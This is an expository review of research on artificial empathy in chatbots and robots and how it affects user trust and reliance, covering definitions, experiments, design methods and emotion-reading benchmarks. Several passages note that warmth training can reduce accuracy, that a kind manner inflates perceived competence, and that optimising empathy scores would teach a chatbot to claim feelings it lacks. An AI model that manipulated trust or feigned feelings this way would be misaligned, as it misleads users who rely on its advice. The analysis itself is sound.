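# Empathy in AI systems and its effect on users' trust

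## What do empathy and trust mean when one party is a machine?

Artificial empathy is the imitation of empathy by a computer system. A chatbot, animated character or robot that has it responds as if it understood and cared about what its user feels. It may name the user's worry, express regret, or speak more softly. Developers build this behaviour into health services, customer support, teaching software and companion apps, and one of their main reasons is to gain users' trust. People tend to confide in and take advice from those who seem to care about them, and developers hope the same will hold for software.

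Experiments on machine empathy go back at least to 2002, when Klein and colleagues found that people kept playing a frustrating computer game for longer after an agent had given them emotional support in text. Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, lists that experiment and seven later ones, and objects that most of this research has treated empathy as a single thing that an agent either shows or lacks. "Trust" is just as ambiguous, since it can refer to what users say about a system, what they do with its advice, or whether it deserves their confidence. People may tell a researcher that they trust a chatbot yet check everything it tells them, or distrust it yet follow its advice because they have no one else to ask at night.

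### Four kinds of empathy

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when someone sees another person cry and starts to cry too. Sympathy is feeling for someone without feeling the same thing. A friend can be sorry that you are frightened without being frightened. Behavioural empathy is responding to someone's distress with practical help. These terms refer to mental processes and acts in people, but when applied to an AI agent they describe only its language and expressions, and leave open what mental processes, if any, produce them.

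Suppose someone writes to a health chatbot late at night that they cannot sleep, their biopsy result comes on Friday, and they cannot stop thinking about it. The chatbot could answer in several ways.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Poor sleep is common before a test result. Keep the room dark and put screens away. If you are still awake after twenty minutes, get up for a while." |
| Cognitive empathy | "It sounds as if the waiting is the hardest part, and at night there is nothing to take your mind off Friday." |
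| Affective empathy | "Reading this, I feel the dread with you." |
| Sympathy | "I am so sorry you are going through this." |
| Behavioural empathy | "Let's get you through tonight. I can take you through a slow breathing exercise now, or help you write down your questions for Friday." |

Any of the empathetic replies could go on to give the same sleep advice as the neutral one, but they can fail in different ways. The cognitive reply guesses what is keeping the user awake, and the guess may be wrong. The affective reply makes a claim about the chatbot's feelings, which is false if the chatbot doesn't have them. The sympathetic reply, read literally, also makes such a claim, although many people hear "I am so sorry" as a courtesy. The behavioural reply makes no claim about feelings and fails only if the help is no good.

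Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Seitz put cognitive and affective empathy into one experimental condition, because a written sentence such as "I can well understand your concerns" could express either. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* by instructing a language model to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each. But they also give "sympathy" as another name for cognitive empathy, whereas Seitz uses it to mean feeling sorry for someone. Findings about "empathy" in different papers may therefore concern quite different things, and the wording that participants read is a better guide to what a study tested than the label is.

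### Perceived empathy, warmth and human-likeness

Experimenters usually measure perceived empathy, which is users' judgement that an agent understands and cares about what they feel. Whether real empathy requires feeling is a separate philosophical dispute that experiments on trust don't need to settle. Users cannot see inside the system, so any effect of empathetic language on their trust depends on how they interpret the words.

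Perceived empathy needs to be measured because it depends only loosely on what a chatbot is scripted to say. Seitz showed 177 people recordings of four medical chatbots and asked them to rate how much empathy they felt in each, on a scale from 1 to 7. The chatbot with no empathetic phrases still scored 3.67. The one that expressed sympathy scored 4.45, the one that expressed understanding 4.57, and the one that only offered help 4.95, though the differences among these three could be due to chance. So people perceive some empathy even in plain, orderly questioning, and an offer of help can seem as empathetic as an expression of sympathy.

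In the language-model experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, the affective setting raised ratings of perspective-taking more than the cognitive setting, which was meant to produce it. Among the 57 participants who used the empathy versions, moving the affective setting from minimal to maximal raised ratings of how well the AI took their perspective by 0.46 of a point on a seven-point scale, and ratings of how far it shared their feelings by 0.90. The cognitive setting raised perspective-taking ratings by only 0.31, but it raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80. Users may have experienced what the researchers called cognitive empathy mostly as good, relevant answers, which is a reason for caution when a study credits cognitive empathy with an effect on trust.

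Warmth is the impression that someone is friendly and has good intentions. It is broader than empathy, which is one sign of it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made a chatbot warm by having it open its answers with "Amazing question!", scatter emojis and offer to explore the topic further. The questions were about forests and elephants, and none of these additions showed an understanding of how anyone felt. Yet people who find an agent warm readily conclude that it is empathetic too. When Kadambi and colleagues gave a second group a chatbot that varied in warmth, raising warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of shared feeling by 1.68 points, nearly twice the effect of the instruction to show affective empathy. The comparison is rough because the groups and instructions differed, but it suggests that ratings of perceived empathy depend a good deal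 on how friendly the chatbot seems.

Human-likeness is distinct from both empathy and trust. Seitz gave a chatbot the name Jan and a photograph of a male doctor, without adding any empathetic phrases. In a small test with 32 people, its score for seeming like a person rose from 2.18 to 5.33. In an experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, greater competence strongly raised trust in an agent but had no detectable effect on its human-likeness.

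*A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention to Use* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 375 Chinese university students about AI mental health services, treating human-likeness, empathy and trust as separate judgements. Students who perceived more empathy also reported more trust. Because this was a survey rather than an experiment, it cannot show which judgement came first or whether a general liking for AI explains both.

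### What it is to trust a machine

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a paper about people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters, whether or not it can monitor or control what the other does. Trust therefore requires having something to lose. Asking a chatbot whether having a lump checked can wait until next month takes much more trust than asking it for a limerick. Trust also requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict what this boss will do, so they keep bad news to themselves.

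People decide whom to trust, on this account, by judging three qualities.

- Ability is skill in a particular domain. A chatbot may know a great deal about sleep and little about pathology.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is holding to principles which that person accepts, such as telling the truth when it is unwelcome.

The person's general readiness to trust also matters, most of all before they know anything about the other party. The qualities can vary separately. For example, a kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works can damage an employee's career. In the biopsy case, an empathetic sentence is mainly evidence about benevolence. It is very weak evidence about ability, since "I am so sorry" can precede good or bad medical advice.

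Mayer and colleagues describe how trustworthy someone seems. An agent is actually trustworthy if it deserves the trust, for instance because its answers are accurate, and surveying users cannot establish this.

The scheme needs some adjustment to apply to a machine, because Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to a party that the trusting person perceives as acting with a will of its own, and they define benevolence as a motive. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) replace ability with performance (what the system does and how reliably), integrity with process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that). The motive then belongs to the people behind the machine. This makes better sense of automation, but a user reading "I feel the dread with you" is unlikely to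 have the designers in mind.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. For Mayer and colleagues, trust is closer to an intention. Both papers distinguish trust from the act of relying, which is the most important point for experiments. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, a user who trusts a chatbot may still ring a nurse because ringing is easy, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot may have no time to engage it.

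Designers should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See cite cases of both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Trust should also be specific to the task. Our sleepless user would do well to trust a chatbot's breathing exercise more than its reading of a pathology report.

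### Trust from performance and trust from closeness

Psychologists also distinguish trust by its source. Cognitive trust is based on performance, such as trust in an accountant whose figures have always been right, while affective trust is based on closeness, such as trust in an old friend. These terms are easily confused with cognitive and affective empathy, and "performance-based" and "closeness-based" trust are clearer names.

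In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel (2025) tested whether a robot's performance alone could lead people to trust both its answers and its emotional support. Thirty students, divided into three groups of ten, each worked through twelve visual puzzles beside a small robot resembling a desk lamp. For one group the robot always pressed the button for the right answer, for another it was mostly wrong, and for the third it looked at the screen and gave no answer. Seven of the ten students with the accurate robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of ten with the inaccurate robot and two of ten with the silent one. Across all three groups, one student said they would trust the robot to be there for them when they needed support.

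With ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect on closeness-based trust, and a desk lamp that never speaks gives people little to feel close to. Manor and colleagues reply that the same robot inspired such trust in an earlier study, when it behaved attentively. The concept itself is a harder problem, because they describe closeness-based trust as resting on feelings of closeness and empathy. A questionnaire built on that description already measures part of what an empathetic agent is meant to produce, so a finding that empathy raises this kind of trust is to some extent true by definition. A finding that empathy changes performance-based trust would be more informative.

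### Why manner might affect trust

An empathetic sentence carries little information about accuracy, but two ideas from social science explain why it might still affect trust.

The older view in computing is that people apply social rules to machines. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass report experiments in which people were polite to computers, treated computers with female voices differently from those with male voices, and reacted to a large face on a screen as if it had come too close. Nass and colleagues named this approach "Computers Are Social Actors". In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people apply these rules mindlessly, out of habit, when a machine gives off enough social cues, even if they don't believe it is a person. On this view, an expression of concern should earn a chatbot some of the goodwill it would earn a nurse, even from users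 who know the chatbot is a machine.

This idea does not settle which rules carry over to machines. Seitz draws on research finding that people attribute to machines a moderate capacity to think and act but very little capacity to feel. Politeness does not depend on a computer having an inner life, but a statement like "I feel the dread with you" implies that it has one. Users may find the statement fake, in which case the agent loses what Seitz calls perceived authenticity. Habits can also change since the classic experiments, which used the computers of the 1990s, and people who talk to chatbots every day may by now have expectations that apply only to chatbots.

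The other idea is that people judge each other on warmth and competence. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, argue that anyone meeting a stranger must decide at once whether the stranger means well or ill (warmth), and then whether the stranger is able to act on those intentions (competence). Warmth corresponds closely to benevolence in the model of Mayer and colleagues, and competence to ability. Empathy is evidence of good intentions, so it should first raise perceived warmth, which should then raise trust.

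It remains open how much warmth should count in judging whether an answer is correct, but people do not fully separate warmth from competence. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, the change from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived competence by 0.40 of a point, and the same change in competence raised perceived warmth by 0.86. Part of the first effect may reflect a real difference in competence, because the language model wrote its replies live and the instruction to be cold may have produced less substantial answers. But if some of it is spillover, a kind manner makes a chatbot seem slightly more competent than it is.

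### Measuring trust and reliance

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. Seitz asked participants how far they agreed with six statements. Most of the six concern willingness to depend on the chatbot, such as "I would not hesitate to follow the chatbot's advice", which fits the definition of trust by Mayer and colleagues. One is more general and says that the chatbot seemed trustworthy. Kadambi and colleagues asked a single question about trust, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", and left participants to decide what they would be trusting it to do. Measures of perceived empathy also vary in detail. Seitz used several statements for each kind of empathy, for example that the chatbot could put itself in the patient's shoes, while Kadambi and colleagues used one question about shared feeling and another about taking the user's perspective.

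Questionnaires record what people say, often about an imagined illness or a task with nothing at stake. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether people accept advice, check it or reject it. To observe it directly, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, correct for three questions and wrong for the other three. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. The researchers recorded whether each participant chose the chatbot's answer and whether the choice was right, and a browser extension counted the web pages the participant opened while answering. They measured trust separately, as a general attitude towards chatbots.

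Researchers can tell good reliance from bad by controlling whether the advice is right. Suppose the sleepless user asks about a herbal sleep remedy. The machine could correctly advise checking with a pharmacist before combining it with prescription medicines, or wrongly say that herbal remedies never interact with them.

| | The user accepts the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
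| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance: the user asks the pharmacist | Under-reliance: the user takes the remedy without asking |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the user takes the remedy, thinking it safe | Appropriate rejection: the user asks the pharmacist anyway |

Checking is a step toward one of these outcomes, and it takes time, so a user who checked everything would gain little from having an adviser. Agreement with a correct answer is also ambiguous, because the user may have known the answer already. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking for the user's answer before showing the advice, then seeing whether it changes.

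Whether users benefit from accepting more of an agent's advice depends on how often the agent is right. If an agent is right 80 times in 100, and a user accepts 70 per cent of its advice without being able to tell good from bad, the user accepts 56 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, handling 62 of the 100 correctly. If an empathetic manner raises acceptance to 90 per cent for right and wrong advice alike, the user handles 74 correctly, despite accepting 18 wrong answers instead of 14. But if the agent is right only 40 times in 100, the same rise in acceptance reduces the user's correct decisions from 46 to 42.

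If every mistake did equal harm, trusting an agent would be better than distrusting it whenever the agent was right more than half the time. But medical mistakes seldom do equal harm. A user who turns down a useful breathing exercise has a bad night, while one who wrongly believes that a remedy is safe with any prescription could end up in hospital.

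## How is a text-based system made to respond with empathy?

A text-based system can only read the user's words and reply in words. To respond with empathy, it needs to detect the user's state, infer what caused it, choose a way of responding, and word the reply. Early systems used separate software for these steps or skipped some of them. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, does all four with one network.

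### One message, four steps

Suppose the user who is waiting for a biopsy result writes: "Result's on Friday. Everyone keeps telling me it'll be nothing, so that's great."

1. Detecting the state. The only word here for a feeling is "great", and the user doesn't mean it. They are probably frightened, and a little angry with the people around them.
2. Inferring the cause. The biopsy explains the fear but not the anger, which seems to come from friends whose reassurance leaves no room for the fear.
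3. Choosing a strategy. The system could reassure, inform, acknowledge the feeling, ask a question or offer help. Reassurance is what the user is complaining about, so it is better to acknowledge the fear and then ask about it.
4. Wording the reply. "It must be lonely to keep hearing it'll be nothing when you're the one waiting. What worries you most about Friday?"

Mistakes in the early steps make the later ones wrong too. A system that takes "great" literally will congratulate the user. One that detects the fear but misses the cause of the anger may write "I'm sure it will be fine", as the friends did.

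Wording is the easiest step to change on its own. Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, built two versions of a chatbot that advised tenants, both following the same legal logic. The empathetic version replaced "This problem can be solved" with "We can solve this together" and "the deposit" with "your deposit". It also thanked users for what they told it and sometimes added "We truly care about you and your experiences". These phrases would suit almost any tenant, whatever they felt. A system can therefore sound empathetic without detecting or inferring how the user feels, as the first famous chatbot did.

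### Scripted systems

ELIZA was a program that held typed conversations, most famously in the style of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that a keyword in the user's sentence triggers a rule that takes the sentence apart, and another rule assembles a reply from the pieces. A rule for "telling me", for example, could keep whatever follows those words and attach it to "How do you feel when people tell you". Our user's "telling me it'll be nothing" would then become "How do you feel when people tell you it'll be nothing?" That is a good question, but the program has not identified a feeling or a cause. The same rule would turn "reception kept telling me the wrong ward" into "How do you feel when people tell you the wrong ward?"

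Thirty years later, researchers tested whether a scripted program could calm people annoyed by a computer. *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) first described the experiment briefly, and a full account followed in 2002. Seventy people played an adventure game in a web browser for five minutes, with a chance of winning $100. For half of them, the character kept freezing while the clock kept running. Each person then filled in one of three questionnaires on the computer. The first ignored feelings and didn't let people report the delays. The second let people describe the problem and how they felt about it. The third asked mostly the same questions as the second, but responded to what people said about their frustration.

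The responses followed a fixed order. For someone very frustrated, the program began "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game", then asked "Is that about right?" and offered choices for correcting it. It then gave a statement of empathy matched to the level of frustration, such as "That must feel lousy", and finally an apology from the computer for its part in the experience. The program asked users about their frustration instead of having to detect it, and it didn't have to infer the cause because the researchers had arranged the delays themselves. Users could also correct the program when it got the feeling wrong, which they can't do with many later, more sophisticated systems.

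Everyone then played the game again without delays. The game was deliberately dull, and people could stop after three minutes or continue for up to twenty. Those who had received empathetic responses played significantly longer than either of the other groups. There was no detectable difference between those who had vented to the computer and those who had been ignored. All three questionnaires used friendly language, so friendliness alone is unlikely to explain the longer play.

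Klein and colleagues conclude that the program relieved frustration. But it also lengthened play among people whose game had never frozen, and a test found no difference between the two situations. The program may simply have created goodwill towards the computer. The full version, by Klein, Moon and Picard, also discusses possible misuse. One possible misuse is clear from the result, because the responses made people more willing to keep using the system that had frustrated them.

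### Modules and training data

A script works when its author knows in advance what will upset people, but for open conversation, developers needed software that could handle any topic. One of the largest attempts was XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. It had reached 660 million users by the time *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) described how it worked.

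The empathy module of the chatbot XiaoIce first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own. When a user said of a singer called Ashin, "I don't like him, neither dislike him", the module replaced "him" with the name. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, then fill in a form with the topic, the user's intention (one of eleven, such as greeting or requesting), the user's emotion (one of five types), the user's opinion of the topic, and details such as age and interests from a stored profile. Hand-written rules use this form to produce a second one that specifies the reply. When the same user asked "You like Ashin that much, huh?", the first form recorded a neutral mood and a neutral opinion, and the second specified a happy, positive reply. The reply also had to suit XiaoIce's invented character, an affectionate 18-year-old girl.

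To produce the words, XiaoIce searches a database of past conversations for up to 400 candidate replies, and a neural network writes up to 20 more. A ranking program picks one. Both forms influence the network at every word it writes. The system encodes them as lists of numbers, **e**<sub>Q</sub> for the user and **e**<sub>R</sub> for the reply, and combines them as

**v** = σ(**W**<sub>Q</sub><sup>⊤</sup>**e**<sub>Q</sub> + **W**<sub>R</sub><sup>⊤</sup>**e**<sub>R</sub>)

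The **W**s are weights that the network learns in training, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The network then uses **v** and the words so far to choose each next word.

The form has no entry for why the user feels as they do, and the closest is the topic. For our user, it might record sadness about a medical test, but not the friends' unhelpful reassurance. Zhou and colleagues tested the module on users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found no significant change in conversation length. The number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, which they credit to the module, but such growth can have many causes and does not show that anyone felt better understood.

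Developers can also train a network on examples of people being empathetic, instead of writing rules by hand. For *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) hired 810 people to write such examples, producing a dataset of 24,850 short conversations called EmpatheticDialogues. One person in each pair chose an emotion from a list of 32, such as "proud" or "terrified", described a time they had felt it, and then told their partner about it. The partner saw neither the emotion word nor the description, so had to work out the feeling from the conversation, as a chatbot would.

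Networks trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations wrote fluent English but tended to reply insensitively. When told "Someone came to my door with a gun the other day", one replied "I'm not sure if you're joking or not". After fine-tuning on the EmpatheticDialogues dataset, which took about an hour on one processor, it replied "Oh no! What did you do?" Its average empathy score from human judges rose from 2.31 to 3.25 on a five-point scale, while replies written by people scored 4.19. Another system picked its replies from existing sentences. Replacing the Reddit sentences with ones from EmpatheticDialogues raised its score from 2.82 to 3.45 without further training.

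Rashkin and colleagues also added an explicit emotion detector, which put a word such as "proud" in front of the user's message. This raised the best system's empathy score from 3.71 to 3.93. But a topic label raised it to 4.03, so the benefit may have had little to do with emotion. The networks seem to have learned to match replies to feelings without a separate step to name them. Their training examples were also rather uniform. When the speaker was sad, the listeners' most common content words were "sorry", "oh" and "hear".

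Judges are slow and expensive, so researchers also wanted to measure empathy in text automatically. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a scheme that scores a reply from 0 to 2 on each of three mechanisms. The example replies all answer the message "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

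| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: expressing warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: communicating an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: asking about what the person has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

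Eight trained raters applied the scheme to 10,143 replies that people had written on Reddit and on TalkLife, an online support network. The researchers then trained a program to do the same. On TalkLife replies, it matched the human score for interpretations 87.5% of the time, but a program that always answered "0" would have been right about 78% of the time.

The scheme scores specific language above stock phrases, which makes it useful for checking chatbots' replies. But Sharma and colleagues designed it for replies written by people, and it doesn't suit chatbots well. A reply that only gives advice scores zero on every component, although participants in Seitz's study found an offer of help at least as empathetic as an expression of sympathy. The top score for emotional reactions goes to replies that name a feeling of the writer's own, so training a chatbot to maximise its total score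 would teach it to claim feelings.

### Setting the manner of a language model

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its training text includes many conversations in which people comfort one another, so it can produce an empathetic reply without a form, a rule or a special dataset. Developers can still make it take an explicit step before replying. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on naming the emotion that a situation would cause. One prompt told the model to appraise the situation, which means judging what it implies for the person, before answering. The model's performance depended on the prompt.

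The cheapest way to set a model's manner is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Kadambi and colleagues used one to create the chatbots in their experiment. Their prompt described cognitive empathy as taking the user's "psychological point of view" and affective empathy as "fellow feeling". It also told the model to answer the question, keep to eight sentences and never mention the prompt. Shorter instructions can work in the same way:

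| Kind of empathy | Instruction in the system prompt | A reply that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | "Work out what the user feels and why, and put it into words. Do not claim feelings of your own." | "You're scared, and it's hard to say so when everyone insists it's nothing." |
| Affective | "Share the user's feeling and let it show in your reply." | "My heart sinks with yours each time someone waves it away." |

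A prompt gives only rough control over how much empathy users perceive. Participants in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues could distinguish all three levels of affective empathy, but for cognitive empathy they could reliably distinguish only the lowest level from the highest.

Fine-tuning can make a model respond with empathy without instructions in the prompt. A developer can take ordinary conversations, have people or another model rewrite each reply to sound more caring while keeping its content, and train the model on the rewritten versions. Training adjusts the model's weights so that caring wording becomes more probable. The same weights also produce the model's factual answers, and training for warmth can make those answers less accurate.

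The third method, training on human preferences, doesn't require anyone to write a model reply. People see two answers to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. It learns scores that fit the choices, usually by treating the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

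If answer A scores one point more than answer B, for example, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to choose answers that acknowledge their feelings, the model will acknowledge feelings more often, even though nobody defined empathy or asked for it. The weakness is that the model learns whatever people choose in these comparisons, including habits that they like at first but tire of later.

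Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, can also use a reward based on a measure of empathy. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) used this approach to adjust how empathetic a model's replies were, and tested the result on EmpatheticDialogues and on conversations from two Reddit forums.

### How well models read emotions

Language models do very well on standard tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five such tests to six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. The EmoBench test presents short scenarios and asks what someone feels and why, including cases where two people would react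 differently to the same event. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) uses it as a basis for further training.

Models do less well on harder tests. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 questions and scenarios, each in Chinese and English. All nine were worse at recognising hidden emotions than apparent ones. In Chinese, GPT-5 scored 67% on apparent emotions and 58% on hidden ones. In English, it scored 60% and 32%, and no model exceeded 39% on hidden emotions.

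In one scenario, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without explaining why, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most of the models mistook this polite resistance for hurt, whereas the answer key lists dissatisfaction. Irony also requires a reader to look past the literal words, and a model might recognise "so that's great" as sarcasm but still miss a colleague's resentment. Either mistake would lead to the wrong strategy, since someone who is angry rarely wants consolation. People would not necessarily do better on such items. They averaged 56% on the older tests, which suggests that they often disagree with an answer key too.

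Models also differed widely in judging how serious a crisis was. On a five-level scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level 77% of the time in Chinese, and GLM-4.5 only 34%. Most models tended to overestimate the risk. Several gave a raised risk rating to a user who complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but our user could get a crisis-line number in reply to a sarcastic remark.

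Reading emotions well and replying well turned out to be different skills. Lv and colleagues compared the models' replies in pairs and ranked the models by how often their replies won. In English, GPT-5 was more accurate than Kimi K2, a Chinese model, on the questions about emotions and social situations (54% against 47%). But GPT-5's replies won only 1.4% of their comparisons with Kimi K2's, excluding draws. GPT-5 tended to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then give a structured list of options. Its replies ranked last of the nine models for natural expression in English but second for helping users manage their emotions, so the lists may have been useful even though they sounded cold.

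The models' performance also varied by language. Compared with the other models, GPT-5 was better at reading emotions in Chinese than in English, but better at replying in English. The researchers suggest that it applied English conversational habits to Chinese users. Replies from Doubao, a model made by the Chinese company ByteDance, ranked highest in Chinese but lower in English. In one scenario, a wife cooks an anniversary dinner and her husband comes home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao's reply recognized this contrast, which the wife had not mentioned. However, two languages represent only a few of the world's cultures, and the test itself may explain part of the gap. Every model, Chinese or American, did worse on hidden emotions in English, possibly because some scenarios lost their clues in one of the two versions.

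### Formulaic replies and long conversations

Language models also tend to give everyone much the same reply. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, divided supportive replies to Reddit posts into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling and giving advice, and looked for a common order. The usual reply may open with "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then restates and validates what the person said, and moves on to advice and information, often with more encouragement in between. Our user might read, "I'm sorry you're going through this. Waiting for results is stressful, and it's completely understandable to feel anxious. You could try limiting how much you read online."

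This template matched 83–90% of the replies from three models, but only 40% of those from people with a background in psychology. The researchers had fitted the template to these replies, so a second set of posts is a fairer test. In that set, it matched 60–83% of replies from three newer models and 6% of popular comments by Reddit users. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because Reddit users often told stories of their own, which the template leaves out and a model could not truthfully tell. A more worrying difference is that only 1–11% of the models' replies in the first set contained a question. When the cause of a feeling is unclear, the surest way to find it is to ask, as the program for frustrated players did in the 1990s.

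Whether formulaic replies count as a failure depends on the comparison. Readers in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study rated the models' replies as more empathetic than the human ones. When Lv and colleagues compared models with one another, those that relied on phrases such as "I understand how you feel" did worse. These findings are compatible, since a reply can follow a familiar order and still say something specific. Lv and colleagues attribute the stock phrases to training on human preferences, which they say rewards them. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models in different ways.

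A stock phrase that comforts someone on Monday may irritate them by Thursday, and replies to single posts cannot show when that happens. Long conversations also require memory. XiaoIce kept a lasting profile of each user but cleared its record of the conversation at the start of every session, and conversations in EmpatheticDialogues averaged just over four messages. Suppose a user who has been afraid all week about a biopsy returns on Saturday and writes only "Well, they were right." Someone who remembers the week's conversations will understand that the biopsy was clear and that the user may feel embarrassed as well as relieved, but a system without that memory cannot tell whether the news is good.

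With a few sentences of instruction, an operator can get an ordinary language model to write a fitting, well-liked reply to a single message in which someone says roughly what is wrong. The models of 2025 could not do this reliably when the message hid the feeling or its cause. Developers have since replaced them with stronger models, which may well do better. A developer who judges replies one at a time, by how much readers like them, is unlikely to notice when a model has misread someone, because a warm, general reply reads well even when it responds to the wrong feeling.

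## What do a face, a voice and a body add?

An embodied agent has a visible body, either animated on a screen or physical, like a robot's. It can use more than words both to understand the user and to reply. If our user says aloud "Everyone keeps telling me it'll be nothing, so that's great", a flat voice or a tight smile may reveal sarcasm that wouldn't show in a transcript. The agent can then soften its tone, look concerned and nod. But it can also look concerned at the wrong moment or talk over the user, mistakes that can't happen in a typed chat.

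### Reading a face and answering with one

In *Empathic Grounding*, Arjmand, Nouraei and colleagues (2024) built such a system for Furhat, a robot head with a projected, animated face. The system follows the same steps in each turn of the conversation.

1. A camera and a microphone record the user. Software transcribes the speech and labels the facial expression 15 times a second, using eight categories such as sadness, fear and contempt.
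2. The system keeps the two most frequent labels from the turn, ignoring "neutral".
3. A language model receives these labels with the robot's question and the user's words, and names the user's main emotion.
4. The model also picks an expression for the robot (neutral, sad, happy, concerned or surprised), chooses whether it should nod, and writes a short reply.

The labels describe facial expressions, which can be misleading. Someone who smiles bravely while talking about a biopsy may get the label "happiness", and the model then has to reconcile that label with words that express fear.

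The robot's expression matters because speakers look for evidence that a listener has understood them. Clark and Brennan rank a nod or "uh-huh" as weaker evidence than a reply that demonstrates what the listener has understood. Arjmand and colleagues place a brief sad look between the two. The look shows that the listener has caught the tone of the story, and it doesn't interrupt the speaker.

In one test, a robot interviewed people about a past episode of pain. A hidden operator chose its questions, while its reactions were automatic. People rated this robot higher on empathy, understanding and trust than one that gave only neutral listening signals. But the sample was just 18 people, according to *Empathic Prompting* (2025). The empathetic robot also tailored what it said to each person's story, so its words may explain the result better than its face does.

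Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle to making robots' faces expressive. In *An android can show the facial expressions of complex emotions*, Japanese and German participants rated the face of Nikola, a childlike android, which successfully showed 17 of 22 expressions. What people know about a robot also affects what they see in its face. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, 60 people rated the same faces as more positive after hearing good stories about the robots and more negative after bad ones.

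### Nods, murmurs and pauses

Human listeners respond while the other person is still speaking, with nods and sounds such as "mhm". A robot needs a rule for when to give these signals. In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) used software that tracks the pitch and energy of the speaker's voice. One cue for a signal is a pause of 800 milliseconds after at least a second and a half of speech. Signals are at least three seconds apart. A language model classifies the person's words as positive, neutral or negative, and the robot responds with "oh wow!", "uh-huh" or "oh no..." and a matching expression.

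Sixty people, in three groups of twenty, answered nine increasingly personal questions from a Furhat robot. The robot only asked the questions in the first group, added listening signals in the second, and also paraphrased and validated each answer in the third. The median number of utterances rose from 249 in the first group to 499.5 in the second and 625.5 in the third. Listening signals alone made little difference to ratings of how well the robot paid attention, which were 2.45 on a four-point scale in the first group, 2.60 in the second and 3.40 in the third.

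Neither trust nor perceived empathy differed reliably between the groups. Median trust scores were 3.0, 3.0 and 2.5 on a five-point scale. People told the third robot more about themselves but did not report more trust in it. One possible reason is that hearing "oh no..." in the middle of an answer encourages people to keep talking, whatever they think of the listener. With twenty people per group, the study could also have missed a modest difference in trust.

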